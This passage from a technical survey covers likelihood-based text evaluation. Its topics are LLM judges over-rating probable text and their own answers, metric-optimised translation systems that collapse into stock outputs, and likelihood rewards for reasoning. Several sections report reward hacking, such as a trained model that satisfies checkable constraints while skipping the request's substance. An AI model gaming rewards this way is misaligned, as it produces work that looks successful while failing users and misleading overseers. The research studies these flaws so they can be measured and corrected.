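Random errors in the human ratings could produce a positive BiasScore without any bias. If probable outputs really are better on average, and the judge measures quality more accurately than the raters do, its ratings will follow likelihood more closely than theirs. Suppose that the judge's errors and the raters' errors are independent of each other and of likelihood, and that both sets of ratings have the same spread. With Q for true quality, L for likelihood, J for the judge and H for the human ratings, the expected value is roughly

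BiasScore ≈ r(L, Q) × [r(J, Q) − r(H, Q)] / √(2 − 2 × r(J, H))

GPT-3.5's ratings for data-to-text correlated at 0.48 with the human ratings. Even if GPT-3.5 were a perfect judge of quality, likelihood would need a correlation of about 0.75 with true quality to produce the observed 0.38. If GPT-3.5's correlation with true quality were below about 0.91, random errors could not produce 0.38. Random errors are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

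A greater difficulty is that the researchers could not get the probabilities they needed from GPT-3.5, so they used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5 over-rated text that was probable under Llama 2 more than Llama 2 did (a BiasScore of 0.38 against 0.17). One might expect the opposite if a judge's own probabilities drove its ratings. Both judges may be responding to something that makes text probable under most models, such as a plain, conventional style. Length could also explain the result, because LS is a total, so a judge that was harsher than people on long outputs would get a positive BiasScore.

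### Low-perplexity summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar tendency in GPT-4 when it rated SummEval summaries. They grouped the summaries by rating and computed each group's average perplexity, again with a substitute model, text-davinci-003. The table compares summaries rated 2 with summaries rated 5.

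| Quality | GPT-4, rated 2 | GPT-4, rated 5 | Experts, rated 2 | Experts, rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Consistency with the source | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

The experts also gave higher ratings to more probable text, so only the difference between them and GPT-4 suggests a bias. The difference is largest for coherence, where perplexity falls by 2.81 between GPT-4's groups and by 0.44 between the experts'. For consistency, the falls are 1.55 and 0.99, and for fluency they are almost equal. The fluency result fits Ohi and colleagues' explanation, but the modest gap for consistency suggests that this bias distorted GPT-4's judgments of fidelity less than those of coherence.

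GPT-4's ratings also varied with the perplexity of the article being summarized. Articles whose summaries it rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, while those whose summaries it rated 5 averaged 6.51. For the experts' ratings of 2 and 5, the averages were 7.67 and 7.63. A predictable article does not make its summary more coherent, and the experts' ratings show no such trend, so GPT-4's ratings probably reflected how familiar the material was.

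Mathematical answers can be checked without relying on anyone's taste. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) sorted solutions to mathematical problems into ten groups by their perplexity under the judging model. The higher the perplexity, the more the judges leaned towards calling a solution wrong. But the researchers did not vary perplexity separately from other features, so an unusual style or method could produce the same trend.

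### Is self-preference a preference for probable text?

Prompted judges also tend to favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that they do so because a model's own text has low perplexity for that model. The researchers used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Their measure of self-preference is

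bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models. For three of the models the difference was negative, meaning that they undervalued their own answers.

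GPT-4's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because mistaken human votes can change this measure a lot. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so a fair share of its few recorded losses may be mistakes. An unbiased judge that always picked the better answer would still get a bias of about 0.36 if 5% of the human votes were wrong at random, and about 0.78 if 10% were.

To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexities. Four of the six open models favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, as did newer Llama models. They then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Their self-preference therefore seems to come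 from familiarity with the text rather than from recognising who wrote it.

GPT-4, the model with the most self-preference, was not part of this analysis because its perplexities were unavailable. In the examples Wataoka and colleagues examined, its preferences were often about style. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

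### How much perplexity explains

Judges also tend to favour English answers over those in other languages, which could be another form of the same bias. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this with translated multiple-choice questions. They instructed the judge to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, often in different languages, and to disregard the language.

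An answer can have a high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. The difference in perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

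Zhou and colleagues then fitted two regressions, one with perplexity alone and one that also included the languages of the two answers:

preference = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in log-perplexity) + an effect for each language pair

Adding language as a predictor alongside perplexity explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The improvement was much smaller for Chinese. So a judge can disfavour a Yoruba answer more than its perplexity would predict.

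The analysis may understate the role of perplexity. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity figures are noisy, which would make language appear to explain more than it does. Differences in how a model splits languages into tokens could add to the noise. Many current models reason before answering, but none of the judges in the perplexity analysis did.

### Separating self-preference from better answers

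A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined this using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but much of it was justified. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, was most common on questions the judge could not answer well.

That pattern suggests another explanation. A judge that cannot solve a problem may vote almost at random, and so will sometimes choose its own wrong answer without favouring it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They started with questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for itself. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful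 answer from a third model and repeated the vote against the same rival:

self-preference = P(votes for its own bad answer) − P(votes for another model's bad answer)

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B's figure fell from 39.1% to 6.8%, while Gemma 2 9B's fell from 43.5% to 22.9%, which is still substantial. The earlier study had reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this with their control applied.

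However, their result is not evidence against likelihood bias. A judge that over-rates probable text regardless of who wrote it will also over-rate probable wrong answers from other models, and the subtraction removes this shared bias. The test isolates the effect of authorship, along with any effect of the judge's own text being more familiar to it.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated about equal in quality. They counted how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer regardless of the order of the two answers, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine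 favoured others, and three showed no clear preference.

The nine models that favoured others are hard to explain by likelihood alone, since a model's own text is usually among the most probable text it can read. Some other influence must have outweighed likelihood in those judges, but the baseline does not show what it was. The baseline covers each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. It therefore corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge's bias for or against its own style.

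Asking the judge to compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking a majority vote, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

### Other explanations: human ratings and style

Likelihood and over-rating can be correlated without one causing the other. The human ratings may be inaccurate, or judges may give higher scores to a style that is also probable.

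Several designs deal with the human ratings. Checkable answers replace them altogether. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, kept them but tested whether they mattered. They collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and fitted a regression for the score that each judge gave:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + β × human rating + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the answer) + other terms

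Here γ is how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other answers with the same human rating. The other terms account for the quality being rated and whether the answer came from a related model. γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but negative for Llama 3 8B, especially on faithfulness.

The researchers then replaced the human ratings with the average ratings of judges from other model families and got similar results, so a flaw specific to the human raters is unlikely to be the cause. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes features such as length and style affect human and judge ratings in the same way. If a judge rates a certain style higher than people do, and also writes in that style, γ will be positive even if authorship and likelihood have no effect.

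Style is a plausible cause of self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of three other models and found that both the style of the answers and the judge's later training influenced it. That training can teach a model both to write in a certain style and to approve of it. The judge would then over-rate text that it finds probable, even though the probability did not cause the higher rating.

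Comparing several judges on the same texts removes part of this problem. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and rate one another's captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They put the judges on a common scale, then compared different judges' scores for the same model's captions. This cancels out any quality or style that appeals equally to all judges, but not a style that appeals to only one. All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the average judge did, and some related models also favoured each other. The researchers suggest that likelihood is the reason, but they did not test this.

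To separate likelihood from style, an experimenter would have to change a text's probability without changing the text. The experimenter could randomly split a set of candidate texts in half and train a copy of the judge on one half, without ratings, until those texts became more probable. The copy and the original judge would then rate both halves. Because the split is random, the halves should be similar in quality and style. If training raised the ratings more for the half used in training than for the other half, the likely cause would be the higher probability of those texts or the familiarity that came with it. The perplexity studies described here compared texts whose probabilities already differed, so they cannot rule out style as the cause.

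## What happens when a model is trained to raise a likelihood score

Correlation with human ratings shows how a metric behaves on texts that existing systems write. Training is a harder test because it pushes a model towards whatever texts score highest, including kinds of text that no test set contains. Suppose one response in 10,000 is nonsense that gets a top score. A sample of 1,000 texts will probably include none, but a training run that generates three million responses would produce about 300 at that rate, and the rate rises because rewarding each one makes the next more likely.

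*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the rate of errors matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger them. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. In another, the reward wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

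### Searching for the most probable text

Text that scores too high can appear even without this kind of training. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation, rather than sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, produces text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that when a model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the n-grams in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

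Maximising the likelihood of human-written text had worked well for training these models, but choosing new text for its high likelihood did not work well. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy, which picks at random among the more probable tokens and excludes the unreliable tail of improbable ones.

Later work looked for causes of repetition beyond the search. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the amount of repetition in the training data strongly affects how much a model repeats itself. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read text from images, still treats repetitive loops as a problem.

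### Translation systems trained on BARTScore and BLEURT

A translation has to match its source, so one might expect less room for degenerate text. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested this by training translation systems to score well on particular metrics. They began with ordinary systems translating between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. In the second stage, the system proposed 12 candidates for each sentence, and training reduced the expected loss:

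expected loss = Σ p(candidate | source) × loss(candidate, reference), summed over the candidates

The loss is low when the metric's score is high, so the system shifts probability towards higher-scoring candidates. The table shows how English-to-German scores had changed by the time each training metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
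|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |

The collapse happened because the systems repeated the same text for many different source sentences. The German-to-English system trained on BARTScore often wrote "Mallorca!" repeatedly, regardless of the source. Its two most common outputs, both of this kind, accounted for 278 of the 3,003 test sentences. More than a third of the translations from the English-to-German system trained on BLEURT were one of two nearly identical hotel reviews praising the location and the staff. BLEURT gave one such review a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123".

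The hotel reviews probably came from the translation training data, which contained many similar sentences. Yan and colleagues suggest that BARTScore tends to favour text that is easy to generate because it is based on generation probabilities. BARTScore also agreed least with the other metrics, and when it guided training, their scores fell in all six language directions. BLEURT, a trained evaluator, was vulnerable too, so the weakness is not confined to likelihood metrics, though COMET was much less affected.

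Yan and colleagues found two fixes for BLEURT. The first was to keep some of the ordinary training loss, which raises the probability of the human reference translation. When BLEURT had 40% to 60% of the weight, scores on the other metrics no longer fell. The second was to train on BLEURT and BERTScore together, after which the system stopped repeating stock sentences. They reported neither fix for BARTScore, so it is unclear whether either would have prevented the "Mallorca!" outputs.

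### A likelihood bonus for following instructions

An October 2026 experiment by Yoon, Seo and colleagues, reported in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, shows the same problem in a newer language model. The experiment used requests with constraints a program could check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the constraints, the model can neglect the rest of the request. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullets. The trained model listed the four names with the right marks but didn't define them.

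Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. By that rule, how probable a response is given both the request and the constraints depends on two things: whether it satisfies the constraints, and how probable it is given the request alone. The program checks the first, but nothing in the reward represents the second. The researchers therefore tried adding it as a bonus for responses that satisfied at least one constraint:

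reward = share of constraints satisfied + 0.1 × exp(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the response's average log-likelihood per token, given only the request, under a frozen copy of the model saved before training. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of its responses from 1 to 10. The table compares training with this bonus to the original model, training on constraints alone, and CALIF, the researchers' alternative.

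| Version | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus raised the likelihood of the responses but lowered their quality more than training on constraints alone did. The text became long and repetitive, with only 17.7% of its two-token sequences distinct, compared with 71.3% before training. Easily predicted tokens improve a per-token average, as in the stress tests with planted repetition.

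The bonus was small, about 0.02 for a response with a log-likelihood of −1.50 and 0.05 for one at −0.68, while satisfying the constraints could earn up to 1. But training compared eight responses to each prompt, and when all eight satisfied the constraints, the bonus alone determined which ones became more likely.

The quality ratings came from a prompted judge, and such judges may rate probable text too highly. That bias would have raised the repetitive responses' ratings, so it cannot explain why they were low.

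CALIF uses the same likelihood but stops rewarding it beyond a certain point. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The log-likelihoods of these two answers, both measured given the request alone, set a lower and an upper limit. A new response gets:

- the constraint reward alone if its log-likelihood is below the lower limit
- the constraint reward plus 0.1 if it is between the limits and satisfies at least one constraint
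- nothing if it is above the upper limit

Removing the upper limit lowered quality to 3.51 and raised the average length to 780 tokens. Removing the lower limit lowered quality to 2.16, the same as with constraints alone. Likelihood was therefore a useful warning sign when it was far too low or far too high, but a poor score to maximise.

Across five model set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6%, while average quality barely changed, from 4.51 to 4.59. Training on constraints alone raised satisfaction to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. CALIF therefore maintained quality but achieved less than half of that gain in constraint satisfaction. In tests on two models, a bonus based on a stronger model's ratings produced higher quality than CALIF, although those ratings used the same prompt as the final evaluation.

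### Rewarding the probability of a known correct answer

Likelihood has worked better as a reward when the scored text is a correct answer that the model did not write. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, used this kind of reward in a method called VeriFree, after two earlier methods had rewarded the log-probability of the correct answer. The model reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The researchers then replace the model's own answer with the correct one, y*, and measure how probable it is:

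VeriFree reward = p(y* | x, z)

If only one string is correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from sampling answers and giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. For example, if the model gives the correct answer "6" a probability of 0.6 after some reasoning, sampled answers would receive a reward of 1 about 60% of the time, while VeriFree would give 0.6 every time, so its training signal is the same on average but less noisy.

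VeriFree raised the base Qwen3-8B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate model that checked the answers reached 65.9%. However, Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens.

Longer answers are difficult because VeriFree multiplies the token probabilities. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average them instead:

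RLPR reward = (1/m) Σ p(y*ₜ | x, z, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to m

where m is the number of tokens in the correct answer. In their example, the token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that comes from one token, which might merely be an unexpected synonym. The averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

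Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the correct answer gets without any reasoning, and set negative results to zero. This stops an answer that is easy to guess from earning a high reward. On TheoremQA, a set of science questions, RLPR raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.4% to 55.4%. When they used the likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average probability, accuracy was 33.5%, lower than before training.

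They also compared the reward with human judgments of several responses to each question, measuring how often the reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one (the ROC-AUC). Gupta and Joshi give RLPR's figure as about 0.90 on general questions, compared with 0.69 for a trained checking model and 0.61 for hand-written rules. The test used only 50 general questions. The responses came from a model that had not been trained on this reward, so the test does not show how well the reward would rank responses optimised to raise it. The benchmark gains are better evidence on that point, because they measure accuracy after training.

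Averaging does not remove the dependence on one wording. If the reference is "8/5" and the model's reasoning leads to "1.6", the model may give "8/5" a low probability even though "1.6" is correct. The same competition between wordings also affects multiple-choice questions. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to VeriFree's training data for mathematics, results improved only slightly, but short mathematical answers have fewer paraphrases than prose does.

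*DARL* (2026) extends RLPR to credit other answers consistent with the reference. It reports gains of 1.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.0 on AIME 24, a mathematics competition. The AIME gain is less impressive than it looks because the test has only 30 questions.

### Long answers and disappearing reasoning

Taking logarithms also avoids the problem of products shrinking to almost zero. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.0000000002. If better reasoning raised every probability to 0.9, the product would be only about 0.00003, so VeriFree's reward would still be almost zero. The log-likelihood would rise from −22.3 to −10.5, which is a clear signal.

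Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. On mathematics questions with short answers, all of them worked about as well as rewarding exact matches when the model always chose its most probable next token. For Llama on the MATH benchmark, accuracy was 43.3% with the log-likelihood reward, 44.2% with VeriFree's and 42.7% with exact matches. When the model sampled its answers, accuracy with the log-likelihood reward dropped to 34.7%, while the other two stayed above 41%. A log-likelihood reward heavily penalises a model for giving the correct answer almost no probability, so it encourages the model to spread its probability over several plausible answers.

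With long answers, such as mathematical proofs, the models learned little or nothing from VeriFree's reward. The log-likelihood reward made the correct proofs more probable, but the reasoning nearly disappeared. Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and its perplexity on the proofs ended at 3.04, the same as after ordinary training on the proofs without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning correlated with a higher reward at the start of training, which may have started the shortening. Penalising short reasoning preserved its length but made the results worse. The researchers judged long answers only by the probability of the reference answer, so the study does not show whether the models wrote better proofs.

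*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared a reward based on the log-likelihood of the correct answer with a right-or-wrong reward, using the same training data. Both gave an average accuracy of 31.5% on mathematics and science. On general questions, the log-likelihood reward gave 36.4% and the right-or-wrong reward gave 34.6%.

### The model's own text and a fixed correct text

These results suggest that rewarding the probability of a model's own text is riskier than rewarding the probability of a fixed correct text. A conditional score is the text-alone score plus PMI, and a model rewarded for its own text can raise the text-alone score by writing more ordinary or more repetitive text. For a fixed answer y* that follows the model's reasoning z, the corresponding sum is

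log p(y* | x, z) = log p(y* | x) + PMI(y*, z, given x)

The first term on the right is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out when training compares those attempts. Only the second term, which measures how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, affects which attempts training reinforces, so bland reasoning gains nothing unless it makes the correct answer more likely.

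The evidence fits this explanation but does not rule out others. Yoon and colleagues rewarded open-ended responses of hundreds of tokens, while most of the successes with fixed answers involve short answers to questions with one correct solution. The experiments also use different models, and the scoring model changes during training in only some of them.

Yan and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison in their translation study, where they also trained with BARTScore's candidate-to-reference direction, which scores the fixed words of the reference. Training still exposed a flaw, though apparently a milder one, in that some suffixes could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. Scoring a fixed text can therefore stop a system from earning a high score by writing "Mallorca!" alone, but it does not penalise everything the system adds. The paper gives no figures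 for this run, so it is unclear how much better the translations were.

A fixed-text reward also needs a correct text for every training example. Metrics such as GPTScore don't need one when they score a summary using only the article, but the system being trained then chooses the words being scored.

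## Methods that separate fluency from fidelity

Ordinary wording raises a likelihood score whether or not the text is true, so several metrics try to remove its effect. The simplest correction takes the text's score given the source and subtracts its score without the source, which gives the pointwise mutual information (PMI). In tests by Tam and colleagues, this subtraction raised BLOOM's accuracy from 32% to 72% on false summaries that real systems wrote for XSum articles. Results from other experiments are more mixed.

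### Subtracting the text-alone score

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, used PMI to judge whether a chatbot's reply is faithful to a document. They kept the conversation so far in the input both times:

PMI-Faith = log p(reply | document, conversation) − log p(reply | conversation)

The BEGIN test set has 11,059 replies from three models, and annotators judged 23% of them fully supported by the document. PMI-Faith identified the supported replies with an F-measure of 0.697, compared with 0.610 for Q², which generates questions about a reply and answers them from the document, and 0.546 for BERTScore. Leaving the conversation out of both inputs lowered PMI-Faith's F-measure to 0.643.

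The comparison does not include the plain conditional score, so it doesn't show how much the subtraction helped. The benchmark also suits PMI because it counts generic replies as unsupported. A generic reply such as "I'm not sure" is about equally probable with and without the document, so its PMI is close to zero. *C-PMI* (2023) makes a similar change to FED, an existing dialogue metric, by replacing its log-likelihoods with PMI values.

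Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, tested subtraction as one part of a metric called FFLM, which combines three comparisons:

- the summary's probability with and without the article
- the article's probability with and without the summary
- the summary's probability given the article, and its probability when the input also contains a copy of the summary

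In the last comparison, an unsupported summary should gain more from the copy, because the article alone does little to predict it. If the model copied perfectly, every token would have a probability of 1 and a log probability of 0, leaving only the ordinary conditional score.

The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings of fidelity. FFLM uses LLaMA 7B. CoP is an earlier metric that makes the comparison with a copy, here using the same version of BART as BARTScore.

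| Metric | FRANK-CNN | QAGS-CNN | SummEval | FRANK-XSUM | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.561 | 0.673 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.080 |
| CoP, with BART | 0.561 | 0.730 | 0.236 | 0.228 | 0.266 |
| LLaMA, text-alone score subtracted | 0.320 | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.200 | 0.209 |
| LLaMA, comparison with a copy | 0.599 | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.247 | 0.194 |
| FFLM, all three comparisons | 0.622 | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.283 |

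PMI, the conditional score minus the text-alone score, did badly on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which often copy sentences from the articles. This may be because PMI has an upper limit. The conditional score cannot exceed 0, so PMI cannot exceed the negative of the text-alone score. A copied summary has a conditional score near 0, which puts its PMI close to that limit, so PMI ranks copied summaries largely by how unusual their text is.

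Comparing CoP with BARTScore is a fairer test of a correction because both use the same model. CoP did better than BARTScore on three of the five datasets, equally well on one and slightly worse on SummEval. Its largest gain was on QAGS-XSUM, which has only 239 summaries, but it also gained on FRANK-XSUM, which has 996.

Jia and colleagues also prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to act as judges, and none had a correlation above 0.19 on any of the five datasets. The much larger ChatGPT had a lower correlation than FFLM on SummEval (0.49) but a higher one on FRANK-XSUM (0.34). All these judges date from 2022 or 2023.

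### CoCo: hiding the matching parts of the source

A summarisation model has learned to write with an article in its input. With an empty input, it can give almost every token a probability near zero, which makes the text-alone score useless. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, therefore removed only the relevant parts of the article. Their metric, CoCo, has four steps:

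1. Choose the key tokens in the summary, such as nouns and verbs, with a program that labels parts of speech. The other tokens stay in the text but do not count, because words like "and" usually have high probabilities and would dominate the average.
2. Mask the parts of the article that match the key tokens. The mask can cover the matching token, five tokens around it, its whole sentence or the whole article.
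3. Run the model once with the original article and once with the masked one, and record the probability of each key token.
4. Average the differences.

With X for the article, X′ for the masked article and Y′ for the set of key tokens, the formula is

CoCo = (1/|Y′|) Σ [p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − p(yₜ | X′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)], summed over the key tokens

In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday. The summary says "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday." Masking lowers the probability of "Monday" by 0.63 and of "Augusta" by 0.41, but of "American" by only 0.03. The article does not mention that Woods is American, so the model must have predicted the word from something else.

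CoCo subtracts probabilities, not their logarithms, so correct words that remain improbable add little to the score. If the article raises a rare surname's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the gain is 0.099, compared with 0.4 for a common word that rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With logarithms, the surname would gain more than the common word, 4.6 versus 0.6.

Masking whole sentences gave CoCo a Pearson correlation with fidelity ratings of 0.588 on QAGS-CNN, 0.241 on QAGS-XSUM and 0.420 on SummEval. The best of the other metrics tested reached 0.492, 0.200 and 0.380. Masking the whole article lowered CoCo's correlations to 0.553, 0.196 and 0.412. Xie and colleagues suggest that too large a mask weakens the effect of the model's learned language patterns, which the subtraction is meant to measure, while too small a mask lets the model predict the hidden words from their surroundings.

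Xie and colleagues did not compare CoCo with the plain conditional score either. In later tests, BARTScore's correlations on QAGS-CNN were 0.673 and 0.714, both higher than CoCo's. On QAGS-XSUM, its correlations were 0.080, far below CoCo's, and 0.227, slightly below it, but CoCo's model had further training on XSum for that test. These figures come from different papers, but they give little reason to think masking improved on an uncorrected score for copied summaries.

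### VisualGPTScore: subtracting only part of the score

Image captions show how the right amount of correction depends on the candidates. VisualGPTScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the average log-likelihood of a caption's tokens given an image, converted back into a probability. To estimate the probability of the caption alone, they replaced the image with random visual noise, often using only one to three noise images. They then divided by a power of that probability:

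corrected score = p(caption | image) / p(caption)^α

On a log scale, this subtracts α times the text-alone score. Setting α = 0 removes the correction, and setting α = 1 gives the PMI.

The drug-trial example shows why a value in between can work best. Summary A, which is true but clumsy, has a conditional score of −14 and a text-alone score of −32. Summary B, which is fluent but false, has scores of −10 and −20. Suppose we add a plain, true summary C, "The drug did not lower the death rate", with scores of −6 and −15.

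| Summary | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, clumsy) | −14 | −1.2 | +18 |
| B (false, fluent) | −10 | −2 | +10 |
| C (true, plain) | −6 | 0 | +9 |

Without a correction, the false summary scores higher than the clumsy true one. With the full correction, it scores higher than the plain true one, C, whose words are so ordinary that the source adds little to their probability. With these invented numbers, both true summaries score higher than the false one only when α is between about 0.33 and 0.8.

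Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with BLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Test | Chance | Image ignored | α = 0 | α = 1 | α tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO-Flickr, words shuffled | 20.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| SugarCrepe, detail replaced | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| SugarCrepe, details swapped | 50.0 | 77.1 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
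| SugarCrepe, detail added | 50.0 | 70.9 | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| Winoground | 25.0 | 0 by design | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |

On ARO-Flickr, a model that ignored the image was right 99.1% of the time, because shuffled captions are not grammatical English. Full subtraction removes that clue. The false captions in SugarCrepe read naturally, yet ignoring the image still gave 71% to 77% accuracy, so the true captions must have been somewhat more probable on average. Full subtraction lowered accuracy here too, while partial subtraction raised it.

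Each Winoground item has two images and two captions, and a model gets a point only if it matches both images to the right captions. A model that ignores the images always picks the same caption for both, so it never gets a point. To choose α for this test, Lin and colleagues picked half of the items at random, tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and measured accuracy on the other half. They repeated this ten times, and the best α averaged 0.855. On other benchmarks, the best α ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

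By Lin and colleagues' theory, α should be 0 if the test captions are distributed like the training captions. But on 1,000 images and captions from BLIP's training data, accuracy was 37.1% at α = 0, 71.7% at α = 1 and 85.7% at α = 0.733. They conclude that the model gives common captions too much probability even when it has an image. The right correction therefore depends on the model's errors as well as the candidates, and a user needs labelled examples to find it.

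### ContrastScore: a strong model against a weak one

Instead of removing the source from the input, a metric can compare two models that both have it. Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, adapted an idea from text generation: a weak model tends to favour repetitive text, so subtracting its probabilities from a stronger model's should remove some of that preference. Their formula is

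ContrastScore = Σ log |p_strong(yₜ) − γ × p_weak(yₜ)|, with t running over the candidate's tokens

They set γ to 0.1 after trying values on Chinese-to-English translation, one of their evaluation tasks. The subtraction is therefore small for most probable tokens. If the strong model gives a token 0.6 and the weak one gives it 0.5, the result is 0.55.

For improbable tokens, subtracting the weak model's probability can raise the score instead of lowering it. In one translation about an anti-counterfeiting "logo", the strong model gave that word a probability of 0.0005 and the weak model gave it 0.066. The formula's absolute difference is 0.006, so the weak model's higher probability raised the word's score about thirteenfold. This moved the translation to first place, where human raters had also put it. But if the strong model gives a token 0.05 and the weak model gives it 0.5, the formula's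 difference is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A token with a probability of only 0.01 under the strong model would score better.

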